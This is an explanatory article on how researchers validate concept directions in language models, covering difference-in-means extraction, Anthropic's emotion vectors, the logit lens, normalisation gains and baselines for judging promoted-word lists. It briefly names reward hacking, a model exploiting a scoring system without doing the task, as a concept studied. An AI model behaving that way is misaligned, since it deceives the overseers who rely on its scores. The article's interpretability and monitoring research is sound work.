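# Checking concept directions in language models with the logit lens and cosine similarity

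## What a concept direction is and what has to be checked

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers take to represent a named concept, such as "desperate" or "honest". A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and then back into text, and there is considerable evidence that some concepts correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. Researchers can use the direction for "desperate" to measure how strongly the concept is present while the model processes a document, which is called probing. They can also add the direction to the model's internal numbers while it generates text and see whether the output changes, which is called steering. Both have uses in AI safety, such as monitoring a model for signs of deception.

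The usual method for finding a concept direction subtracts the average of one set of vectors from the average of another. This always produces a vector, whether or not it represents the concept the researcher had in mind, so the label needs checking. Two quick checks are common. The logit lens multiplies the direction by the model's output matrix and lists the words whose scores rise or fall the most. Cosine similarity compares the direction with other directions on a scale from -1 (opposite) to 1 (the same), and the researcher looks for sensible neighbours and opposites.

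### From tokens to scores

Most language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) divides the architecture into three parts. First, an embedding matrix converts each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, also called blocks. Finally, a language modelling head turns the last vector into a score for every token that could come next.

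Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward component, which works on one position at a time. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + feedforward output

The running total is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that at the first layer this vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, a single matrix multiplication turns it into the model's prediction.

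That multiplication uses the unembedding matrix, W_U. If h is the final residual stream and "norm" is a rescaling step that keeps its numbers within a workable range, then

logits = W_U · norm(h)

The result is one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. If a token's logit rises by 1, the token becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to any token whose logit is unchanged.

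*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) uses Gemma 2 27B, an open-weights model from Google. It has 46 layers, a residual stream of 4,608 numbers and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Its W_U therefore contains 256,000 vectors of 4,608 numbers, one per token. A token's logit is the dot product of that token's vector with the normalised stream (the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products). Every token therefore already has a direction at the output, and its logit measures how far the stream points in that direction.

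The architecture gives each token a direction at the output. The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical conjecture that concepts also have directions, in the layers before the output. It grew out of older word embeddings, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes a residual-stream vector as a weighted sum of concept vectors, h ≈ a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …, with most of the weights at zero. Researchers usually assume that there are far more concepts than dimensions, in which case the concept vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another and can at best be nearly so. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has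 known counterexamples (in some models the days of the week lie on a circle), and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses rather than a single one. Lee and colleagues also argue that a claim about a concept direction is testable only once it names the model, the layer, the concept and the data. "The honesty direction" is therefore always shorthand for a direction in one layer of one model, found with one collection of texts.

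### Where directions come from

The commonest method is difference in means. Collect texts that express the concept and texts that lack it or express its opposite, run both sets through the model, record the residual stream at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = μ(with the concept) − μ(without it)

Here μ is an average taken first over the tokens of each text and then over the texts. The subtraction cancels only what the two sets actually have in common. The choice of the second set matters as much as the choice of the first. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) extracts directions for 1,036 concepts from matched pairs of machine-written stories, and defines each direction by the pair rather than by a single label. One pair contrasts "genuine goal pursuit" with "reward hacking", which means exploiting a scoring system without doing the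 task. Contrasting the same concept with a different opposite gives a different vector.

Estimating a concept direction reliably also takes more texts than its performance as a detector would suggest. With only 8 stories on each side, Scherbakov and colleagues could already sort unseen stories well. Their median AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores above a random text without it, was between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the model. But when they extracted the same direction twice from separate sets of 8 stories, the two versions had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. The similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93 with 128 stories on each side, and two halves of the full set of 1,000 gave 0.994 or better. The logit lens and cosine similarity depend only on where the vector points, so a direction that separates texts well can still be too unstable to interpret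 with either method.

Another source is the weights of a classifier. A linear classifier that tells texts with the concept from texts without it computes a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream, and those weights are themselves a direction. In general it is a different direction from the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use a textbook case, the Fisher discriminant, which has a closed form:

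w ∝ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ is the covariance within each class, which describes how much texts with the same label vary in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the mean difference along noisy directions. For example, in a toy model with two dimensions, the class means might differ by 1 in both, while the variance within a class is 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. The difference in means is then (1, 1), but the discriminant is (0.01, 1), because the first dimension is nearly useless for telling the classes apart. The cosine between the two is about 0.71, so the same data and labels give two directions about 44 degrees apart.

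A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being given a concept in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers then name an entry by looking at the texts on which it is active. Anthropic used this method to report a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Sparse autoencoders are attractive because they can cover many concepts, but Scherbakov and colleagues point to growing evidence that their dictionaries miss the features a model really uses and do worse than simpler baselines on practical tasks.

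### The emotion vectors, step by step

The best-known recent method for extracting concept directions comes from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They began by having that same model write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics (such as a flight delay, a neighbour's fence or a hidden letter in a used book), 205,200 stories in all. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. In one story for "desperate", a freelancer whose rent cheque has bounced carries his games console and headphones to a pawn shop. Without the ban, the direction for "desperate" might capture little more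 than the word itself. Sofroniew and colleagues inspected a sample by hand. Hollowell had to generate a new set of stories of the same size and design, and coded 300 of them. Of these, 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none used the label for that emotion.

Next they ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onward, on the reasoning that by then the emotional content should be apparent. Averaging over all the stories for an emotion e gives μₑ. From that they subtracted the mean across emotions:

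vₑ = μₑ − (1/171) · (sum of μ over all 171 emotions)

This is a difference in means with an unusual second term, the average emotional story instead of neutral text. "Desperate" here therefore means desperate compared with emotions in general. Subtracting the average also removes what the stories share, such as being short fiction about a character in a situation.

Some unwanted material survived the subtraction. Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that activity along the vectors sometimes followed things that had nothing to do with emotion. They therefore had the model write a set of deliberately flat dialogues, with questions about code or geography and no pleasantries, and computed the principal components of the activations on them, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. They kept enough components to cover half of the variance and removed each one from every emotion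 vector:

v′ = v − (v·u₁)u₁ − (v·u₂)u₂ − …

where the u's are the components, each of length 1. On Gemma the same step took away 18% of the variance in Hollowell's vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it smoothed out some token-to-token noise, and that their qualitative findings held without it. They expect some confounds from the stories to remain all the same.

Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way up the model. In Gemma, that is layer 31. Hollowell's complete set has one vector of 4,608 numbers for each of 171 emotions at each of 46 layers.

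Other groups have run smaller versions of the procedure. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) uses 23 emotions, 125 stories for each, and layer 21 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applies it to two open models with nine stories per emotion. The figures from Scherbakov and colleagues may not carry over to emotions, but if they do, a second set of nine stories might give a noticeably different vector.

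### Four claims behind one label

Suppose the recipe has been followed and there is now a vector called "desperate". The name could be asserting any of these:

1. The direction responds to desperation in text. Activations point further along it when a passage involves someone desperate.
2. The direction directly raises the scores of words to do with desperation.
3. Adding the direction to the residual stream makes the model behave in a more desperate way.
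4. The direction stands in the right relation to other concepts, close to "panicked", say, and well away from "calm".

A vector can change a model's behaviour without directly raising word scores. Layers add to the residual stream and do not overwrite it, so a vector added at layer 31 is still part of the sum at the end. Its direct effect is what it contributes to the word scores when W_U acts on that sum. But the fifteen or so layers in between also take the altered stream as input and compute something different because of it, and a behavioural change can come entirely through them.

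Sofroniew and colleagues tested all four. To test the response to text, they searched a large collection of documents for the passages that activated each vector most. They also wrote prompts in which only a number changes, such as the dose of a painkiller somebody has just taken. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg. To test behaviour, they had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The vectors also mostly raised the scores of fitting words, and their relations to one another grouped them into recognisable families.

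Even when all four results agree, there are reasons not to treat any one of them as a substitute for the rest. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, under the linear representation hypothesis, the vector that represents a feature and the vector that best reads it out can be almost at right angles, though not if both vectors must have a length near 1. Lee and colleagues point out that showing a concept is linearly decodable from a layer does not show that the model uses it there to produce its output.

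Sadeghi and Becker compared how well directions detect a concept with how well they steer it in three open models. They built a series of directions running from a regularised version of the discriminant to the plain difference in means, and compared their steering at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, detection worked best near the discriminant end, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked better near the difference in means. On truthfulness, the best detector moved the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference in means did, although on sentiment it steered about as well. So a direction can be excellent at detecting truthful text but poor at making a model more truthful, even when the labelling is correct.

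The logit lens helps check the claim about word scores, and cosine similarity helps check the claim about relations to other concepts. Both are calculated from the vectors and the model's weights, without giving the model any text or observing what it writes. Claims that a direction detects desperation or makes the model act desperate therefore need separate evidence, even if the direction has a coherent word list and sensible neighbouring concepts.

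## How a direction is projected onto the vocabulary

Researchers applied the logit lens to whole activations before they applied it to concept directions. In the blog post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) applied GPT-2's unembedding matrix to the vectors from earlier layers as well as the last, as though the model had stopped there. The results often made sense. After the words "model with 175", for example, the earlier layers gave "million", although the model's final prediction was a comma. nostalgebraist's explanation was that every layer adds to the residual stream, so the vectors tend to keep the same coordinates. But a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still carry out exactly the same computation, in which case the lens would give nonsense.

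Two years later, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to weights instead of activations in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. The output of a feedforward component is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and they projected these vectors one at a time. Projecting one of GPT-2's vectors gave "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended this in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* to the attention weights, and to the change in a model's weights after further training on a new task. A concept direction is a vector in the same space, so the same multiplication works on it.

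### The steps

The final normalisation does two things to the residual stream h. It divides h by a single number, the scale σ(h), and it multiplies each entry by a learned constant called the gain. In the version that Llama, Qwen and Gemma use, σ(h) is the root mean square of the entries of h. (An older version also subtracts the mean of the entries first.) Writing g for the list of gains and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication:

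norm(h) = (g ⊙ h) / σ(h)

To project a direction v onto the vocabulary:

1. Multiply each entry of v by the corresponding gain.
2. Multiply the result by W_U. This gives one score per token: s = W_U (g ⊙ v).
3. Subtract the mean of all the scores from each of them.
4. Sort the tokens by score and look at both ends of the list.

The list runs from the tokens the direction promotes, at the top, to those it suppresses. Sofroniew and colleagues report five of each, while Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens.

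These steps don't divide by σ, because dividing by the scale of v would multiply every score by the same number without changing their order. The steps do require the model to compute its logits from its last vector using only a matrix. Dar and colleagues point out that GPT models do this, whereas BERT and some other older models have a small non-linear network before the output matrix.

### What a score means

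Suppose somebody adds αv to the final residual stream, where α is the strength of the addition, and suppose that σ keeps the value it had before. Then

new logits = W_U (g ⊙ (h + αv)) / σ = old logits + (α/σ) · s

Each token's logit therefore changes by its score times α/σ. Since α/σ is the same for every token, the sorted list ranks tokens by how much v raises or lowers their logits. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses the same fixed-scale approximation to predict how steering a model towards one word shifts the logits of all the others.

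The softmax turns this into a statement about odds. For any two tokens a and b,

new odds of a against b = old odds × exp(α (s_a − s_b) / σ)

Only the difference between two scores appears here, so adding the same number to every score leaves every probability unchanged. This is why step 3 can subtract the mean. The subtraction keeps the order of the list and sets the average token's score to zero, so the sign of a score shows whether a token is above or below average.

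Because probabilities must add up to 1, adding a small multiple of the direction raises a token's probability only if the token's score is above the average score of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Tokens that were already likely have the most influence on this average. A token with a positive score, even one near the top of the list, can therefore lose probability in a context where the likely tokens have higher scores.

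The assumption about σ holds for weak additions and fails for strong ones. If σ′ is the scale after the addition,

new logits = (σ/σ′) · old logits + (α/σ′) · s

The first term shows that the addition also shrinks the existing logits. A vector at right angles to the stream raises the scale by only 0.5% if it is a tenth of the stream's length. If it is as long as the stream, it raises the scale by 41%, and the old logits shrink to 71% of their size. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested steering strengths from zero up to the full length of the activation in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that as α grows without limit, the logits approach W_U · norm(v) and the original text no longer has any influence. The list with the gain applied is therefore also the model's ranking of next tokens under overwhelming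 steering.

All of this concerns a vector added at the very end. If the addition happens at an earlier layer, the final stream is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is everything the later layers add. The logit lens keeps only the direct effect, αv. The approximation gets worse the further v is from the output, and Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trained a correction for each layer because they found the plain lens often brittle. Xenos and colleagues, who print word lists for their own steering directions, accordingly describe them as a view of the directions and not as a direct measurement of how token probabilities change during generation.

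### A worked example

Take a residual stream with three dimensions, a vocabulary of four tokens and a gain of 1 everywhere. The direction is v = (0.8, 0.6, 0), which has length 1, and a researcher has labelled it "sorrow". The score for "tears" is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.8. The full results are:

| Token | Row of W_U | Score | Score minus mean | Length of row | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
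| the | (2, 1, 6) | 2.2 | 1.025 | 6.40 | 0.34 |
| tears | (1.5, 1, 0) | 1.8 | 0.625 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| grief | (2, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 0.425 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| party | (−1.5, 0.5, 0) | −0.9 | −2.075 | 1.58 | −0.57 |

The most promoted token is "the", which has nothing to do with sorrow. Its row is about 70 degrees from v, while the row for "tears" is almost exactly parallel to v. But v has length 1, so each score is the row's length times the cosine of its angle with v, and the row for "the" is more than three times as long as any other.

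Adding this v does raise the logit of "the" more than any other. But a token can reach the top of the list because its row is long, so the top tokens are not necessarily the ones that v points towards. Even for a random direction, the typical size of a token's score is proportional to the length of its row, so "the" would often appear at one end of the list or the other whatever direction the researcher projected.

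Dividing each score by the length of its row removes the effect and gives the cosines in the last column, where "tears" ranks first and "grief" second. However, the cosines don't measure the change in the logits, and they depend on whether the mean row has been subtracted from the rows of W_U. If it is subtracted first, "tears" still ranks first, but its cosine falls from 1.00 to 0.38, and "grief" and "the" tie at 0.22.

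The example also shows how a promoted token can become less likely. If all four tokens start at 25% and we add v with α/σ = 1, the new probabilities are 44% for "the", 30% for "tears", 24% for "grief" and 2% for "party". "Grief" drops from 25% to 24% even though its score is above average.

### Whether to apply the gain

Some published word lists are computed with the normalisation in step 1 and others without it. Dar and colleagues leave it out, arguing that it changes a vector's length but not its direction. That is true of the division by σ but not of the gain, which stretches some dimensions more than others. In the example, a gain of 10 in the second dimension would turn (0.8, 0.6, 0) into (0.8, 6, 0). "Party" would then score 1.8 and "grief" 1.6, so the direction labelled "sorrow" would promote "party" over "grief".

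In Gemma 2 27B, the gains go up to about 82. Hollowell compared the emotion vectors' word lists with and without the gains, and the lists were mostly better without them. With the gains applied, "guilt" dropped out of the top five for "guilty", the list for "sad" filled with word fragments, and the lists for "afraid" and "surprised" both began with unrelated fragments. The list for "angry" stayed clean, and the one for "calm" arguably improved. Hollowell's explanation is that the gains suit a real residual-stream state, which has a normal amount of variation in each dimension. A difference between two averages lacks that variation, so the gains amplify any small components it has in the high-gain dimensions.

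Hollowell concludes that a concept direction should be projected without the gain. This is reasonable if the question is which token rows the direction lines up with. But the derivation above includes the gain. If somebody adds v to the final stream, the model applies the gain to v along with everything else, and the fragments do receive the larger logits. Sofroniew and colleagues describe their lists as showing direct effects on the logits, but don't report whether they applied the normalisation. Choosing the version that gives the tidier list is also risky, because tidiness is what the check is supposed to test. Hollowell did apply the normalisation when he measured at which layer the vectors become legible, because leaving it out would skip a step the model performs between the stream and the logits.

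The damage may be limited to some models and directions. Xenos and colleagues applied the final normalisation to their directions in Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from the same family. The top three tokens for a plain difference in means for "surprise" still included "wow" and "trembling". They print lists for only two concepts, chosen as illustrations, so this is weak evidence.

A software library's default settings can determine whether the gain is included without the researcher noticing. TransformerLens, a widely used library for this research, merges the gain into W_U by default when it loads a model, as Hollowell warns. Multiplying v by W_U therefore includes the gain under the default settings but omits it if merging is turned off. The default settings also subtract the mean row from W_U, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*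 (2026). This doesn't change the order of the sorted list, but it changes any cosine between v and a token's row, as the example showed. Gemma stores each gain as its difference from 1, so code that multiplies by the stored number uses a gain that is too small by 1 in every dimension.

### Models that share input and output embeddings

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the vector that represents "plasma" at the input is also the row that scores "plasma" at the output. Projecting an input vector onto the vocabulary therefore tends to return the input token, and nostalgebraist relied on this as one of the two points where the lens was certain to make sense.

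This creates an ambiguity for a concept direction. Suppose that stories about desperate characters mention rent more often than the other stories do. If traces of the input vectors remain at the layer where the researcher takes the averages, the difference in means will contain some of the input vector for "rent", and "rent" will appear among the promoted tokens even if the model has formed no representation of desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms from the stories, which keeps the label itself from reappearing in this way but doesn't remove the other vocabulary that stories about desperation share.

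How much of the input survives has to be measured. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the vectors stopped resembling the input almost immediately after the first layer. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands in a vocabulary of 50,257, too low to appear in a list of the top five or thirty. But some tokens survived much better than others, and the rare word "plasma" persisted strikingly well. Averaging over thousands of stories could also reveal a trace too faint to see at a single position, if it is consistent. Nothing built into a model with separate input and output matrices would produce these traces, although the model could learn to copy words forward.

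### Parts of a direction that hardly affect the scores

If we add a fourth dimension to the example and set it to zero in all four token rows, the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0, 5) gets exactly the same scores as the old direction, and so the same word list. Yet the cosine between the two directions is only 0.20, an angle of about 79 degrees. Nearly all of the new vector is in the dimension that W_U multiplies by zero. If the vector came from the middle of a model, later layers could still use that dimension.

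Real output matrices have far more rows than dimensions, so adding any direction to the stream usually changes the logits at least slightly. But some directions can have a much larger effect than others, and a model's layers may write much of their output in directions that have little effect. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models of roughly the same size as the smallest GPT-2, projected what each attention component adds to the stream onto the vocabulary, and compared the resulting scores with the model's final logits. The angle between the two was 75 to 96 degrees at every layer, so what the attention components added had little direct bearing on the next word.

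Oskin argues that this placement is useful because attention mixes information from different positions, and keeping that mixture away from the output directions stops it from blurring the prediction. To test this, Oskin rotated the vectors that attention mixes. A rotation of 10 degrees towards the output directions damaged the model's predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. The models are small, and an angle near 90 degrees to the final logits does not mean that the scores are near zero. But the result is a reason to expect that a direction can matter to a model's computation without having a sensible word list.

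A component of the final state can matter for the prediction even if W_U amplifies it only weakly. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) took the 5% of directions that W_U amplifies least and replaced the part of the final state in those directions with its average value, in ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

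The explanation is that the choice of next token can depend on small differences between a few plausible tokens, whereas the logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary, nearly all of which is implausible in any given context. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, a small change in the difference between the logits of "cup" and "glass" can decide between them. Xu found that such differences between leading candidates lie disproportionately in the weakly amplified directions. A concept direction will usually have both strongly and weakly amplified components, and the strongly amplified ones will tend to determine which tokens the logit lens ranks first. Xu did not test concept directions, but a component that decides between "cup" and "glass" could easily have no effect on the top five tokens.

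### Concepts without a token of their own

The logit lens can only answer in tokens. "Desperate" is a convenient concept because common vocabularies have a token for it. When Murphy and Brostow needed words that are single tokens in the vocabularies of five model families, only 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words passed their filters. (The filters also removed very short words and function words such as "which", so the share of single-token words is somewhat higher than a third.)

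The model produces a longer word one fragment at a time, so a direction that promotes the word can at best raise the score of its first fragment at that position, and many other words may begin with the same fragment. Hollowell's list for "proud" contains "prou", and the one for "desperate" contains "desesper", the start of the Spanish word for despair. Those fragments are easy to recognise, but a shorter one such as "des" would not be, even if the direction were good.

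Many concepts that matter for AI safety, such as "reward hacking", are phrases with no single token. Their directions may still promote related tokens. Xenos and colleagues projected a direction for date-related programming in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The top three tokens were "=datetime", "_utc" and ".strftime", which programmers use when handling dates. This list is easy to interpret because programming has a specialised vocabulary. An abstract disposition such as "genuine goal pursuit" has no comparable set of words, so an unhelpful list for that direction would be weak evidence that the label is wrong.

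## Judging the list of promoted words

The projection produces a sorted list of words, and someone has to judge whether the top ones fit the label. Most papers print the first five or ten tokens and leave that judgment to the reader. Reading the list catches directions that are badly wrong, but it is weaker evidence that a label is right, because people easily find themes in short lists of words and a list that fits "sad" might also fit a dozen other labels.

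### Twelve emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues list the five most promoted and five most suppressed tokens for 12 of their 171 emotion vectors. The second column below shows whether the emotion word itself is among the promoted tokens.

| Emotion | Own word in top five | Promoted | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | fragment only | excited, excitement, exciting, happ, celeb | fucking, silence, anger, accus, angry |
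| Inspired | yes | inspired, passionate, passion, creativity, inspiring | surveillance, presumably, repeated, convenient, paran |
| Loving | yes | treas, loved, ♥, treasure, loving | supposedly, presumably, passive, allegedly, fric |
| Proud | yes | proud, proud, pride, prid, trium | worse, urg, urgent, desperate, blamed |
| Calm | no | leis, relax, thought, enjoyed, amusing | fucking, desperate, godd, desper, fric |
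| Desperate | yes | desperate, desper, urgent, bankrupt, urg | pleased, amusing, enjoying, anno, enjoyed |
| Angry | yes | anger, angry, rage, fury, fucking | Gay, exciting, postpon, adventure, bash |
| Guilty | yes | guilt, conscience, guilty, shame, blamed | interrupted, ecc, calm, surprisingly, sur |
| Sad | no | mour, grief, tears, lonely, crying | !", excited, excitement, !, ecc |
| Afraid | no | panic, trem, terror, paran, Terror | enthusi, enthusiasm, anno, enjoyed, advent |
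| Nervous | yes | nerv, nervous, anx, trem, anxiety | enjoyed, happ, celebrating, glory, proud |
| Surprised | no | incred, shock, stun, stamm, 震 ("shake") | dignity, apo, tonight, Tonight, glad |

Nearly all the promoted tokens fit their concept. The "sad" direction promotes "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and most of the word fragments are easy to complete. "Calm" has the weakest list, since "thought" and "amusing" would suit several other moods. Some lists contain less evidence than their length suggests. For example, the list for "proud" includes that word twice, presumably once with a leading space and once without, and "pride" and "prid" add little.

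The suppressed tokens match their concepts less consistently than the promoted ones. "Desperate" suppresses "pleased" and "enjoying", but "angry" suppresses "adventure" and "postpon". The contrast between fun and anger might explain "adventure", but "postpon" is harder to explain. "Loving" suppresses "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly", which look like words of distrust, though that interpretation comes after seeing the list. Some concepts, such as "surprised", also have no obvious opposite, so a messy list of suppressed tokens is only weak evidence against the label.

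Word fragments also make it easy to judge the list too generously. Among the tokens promoted for "happy", "celeb" looks like the start of "celebrate", but it could equally be the start of "celebrity". If "ecc" had appeared among the tokens for "surprised", many readers would have completed it as "eccentric" and counted it as a success.

Sofroniew and colleagues probably didn't choose the 12 emotions in their table based on the word lists, because they use the same 12 in a separate test with prompts that imply an emotion without naming it. But the table leaves out the other 159 vectors and has no baseline.

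### A reproduction on Llama 3.1 8B

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B with all 171 emotions, 205,200 new stories and vectors from layer 21 of 32. Hong judged each list by whether the emotion's own word was among the 20 most promoted tokens, rather than by a reader's impression. It was for 57 emotions, above the pass mark of 20.

Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If every token were equally likely to reach the top 20, and each emotion word had two spellings, we would expect about 0.05 successes among 171 vectors. The 57 successes are far more than chance would produce, even allowing for some tokens reaching the top more easily than others. No such calculation supports the pass mark of 20.

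Two thirds of the emotions still fail. Hong attributes this to emotion words that have no single token, but doesn't report how many of the 171 words lack one, so the success rate among words that could have passed is unknown. The rule can also reject good lists. In the Claude table, "sad" has one of the most convincing lists but would fail a top-five version of the rule.

Hong's first count was 9, which would have been a failure. Llama's vocabulary has separate tokens for "excited" with and without a leading space. The lists contained the token with the space, but the original check looked only for the one without it. Fixing this was clearly right. Papers rarely mention this kind of detail, though it can matter a lot, and researchers tend to look harder for bugs when a result is disappointing.

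In a second test, Hong took five pairs of opposite emotions, such as happy and sad or calm and desperate, and computed the dot product of the token scores for the two emotions in each pair. A negative result means that the two vectors tend to push tokens in opposite directions. All five were negative, which would happen one time in 32 if each sign were a coin toss. But every pair contains a pleasant emotion and an unpleasant one. If mismatched pairs such as proud and bored also give negative results, the test detects valence rather than specific opposites. Hong doesn't report that comparison.

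### What to compare a list with

The easiest baseline to compute is a set of random directions. The researcher projects a few hundred of them and scores their lists by the same rule. This shows how often tokens reach the top just because their rows of W_U are long, and how meaningful a list can look by chance. This baseline is easy to beat, though, because a real concept direction comes from activations on real text, and almost any systematic difference between two sets of texts might give a more readable list than random numbers do.

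Shuffling the labels is a better test of the extraction. The researcher randomly reassigns the same stories to emotions and extracts the vectors again. The new vectors contain sampling noise and quirks of the stories, but no consistent difference in emotion. With many stories, the vectors will be short because the averages being subtracted are nearly equal. They still work for the comparison, since the list for a short vector looks just as definite as the list for a long one.

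Neither baseline tests whether a list is specific to its label. Testing that requires the words of other concepts. With 171 emotions, one could rank all 171 emotion words by their scores under each vector and find the rank of the vector's own word. Its average rank would be 86 if the vectors were unrelated to the labels. This is a harder test than Hong's because an emotion's vector can also promote words that fit other emotions. In the Claude table, "happy" promotes "excited", which is another of the 171 emotions, and "trem" appears under both "afraid" and "nervous".

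In a similar test, a person or a language model acts as a judge and matches the 12 lists, with their labels hidden, to the 12 emotion words. A judge who guesses will get one right on average, however many lists there are. The Claude table would be fairly easy, because its emotions are mostly very different from each other. Matching "afraid", "nervous", "terrified" and "panicked" to their lists would be more informative. Hiding the labels is important because a judge who is asked whether "leis, relax, thought, enjoyed, amusing" has something to do with calm will probably say yes.

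### Counting related words by hand

Counting related words by hand makes the judgement explicit, but the count depends heavily on which words are considered related. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how narrow training can give a model a general trait. They trained Gemma 3 12B to always pick either the safe option or the risky one in a variety of scenarios, without marking which option was risky. Afterwards, the model could identify its own attitude to risk. When they confined the training to a small add-on at one layer, the vectors it contributed pointed along almost the same line at every token they checked. They averaged these vectors and projected the result.

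For the safety vector at layer 22, the ten most promoted tokens were "cautious", "cautions", six words for lowering or reducing in several languages, a Hindi word for "if" or "when", and "clarinet". A strict judge would count only the two words about caution as related to safety, while a lenient judge would also count the six about reduction, since being safe often means reducing a risk. A judge could therefore score the same list as 20% or 80% related, and could choose the rule after seeing the list.

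Wang and colleagues checked the top ten tokens by hand for the risk and safety vectors at layers 20 to 29. Many layers had readable lists, and the share of related tokens fell at roughly the layers where training the add-on worked less well. Checking every layer in the range is better than showing a single example. But they don't give a rule for borderline words such as "reductions", or count how many tokens from an unrelated vector would pass as related to safety.

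Their vectors for other tasks did not seem readable. In one task, the model learned from distances and compass directions that a codename stood for a real city. The vector for Tokyo promoted "teger", "URI", "engender", "uttaa" and other unrelated tokens. Its highest score was 0.072, close to the safety vector's 0.08. Every vector has a top-ranked token, and here that token's score was nearly the same for a readable list as for an unreadable one.

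Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly, without the add-on. For risk and safety, these vectors were less readable than the averaged ones but still promoted many related tokens.

### Choosing which lists to show

Suppose a friendly reader would accept the lists of 5% of meaningless vectors. Among 171 such vectors, eight or nine would pass, enough to fill most of a table of 12. Choosing the best layer for each vector makes this worse. If the layers were independent, trying ten of them would raise the chance of at least one acceptable list from 5% to 40%. Neighbouring layers give similar lists, so the chance would still rise, but by less.

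The fit between a label and a list of promoted words is most inflated when the researcher chooses the label after reading the list. If each of 1,000 possible labels has a one in 1,000 chance of fitting a given list, and the chances are independent, then at least one label will fit 63% of the time. A researcher who starts with "desperate" and writes down the expected words before reading the list tests only one label, so a chance match is much less likely.

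The extraction method is another choice. Xenos and colleagues compared the top three tokens for "surprise" in Gemma 2 9B under five methods:

- A plain difference in means, and a variant that uses the main direction of variation between two sets of texts, both gave "wow", "trembling" and "prelude".
- The principal components of the "surprise" texts gave "disappeared", "murdered" and "washable".
- A method that rotates activations within a plane gave "MENAFN" (a news agency), "tears" and "Tears".
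- Their own method, which filters out directions along which other concepts vary too, gave "suddenly", "shocking" and "unexpectedly".

For date-related programming in Qwen3-8B, where their own method gave the programming terms mentioned earlier, the difference in means gave "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests".

An unreadable list can therefore be a reason to doubt a particular vector without being a reason to doubt that the model represents the concept. It is unclear how far the comparison generalises, since it covers only these two concepts and Xenos and colleagues tuned the methods' settings separately. Their caveat about token probabilities during generation also applies to all five methods. They had steered towards 50 concepts from one benchmark alone, so a count over all 50 would have been more useful than the two examples.

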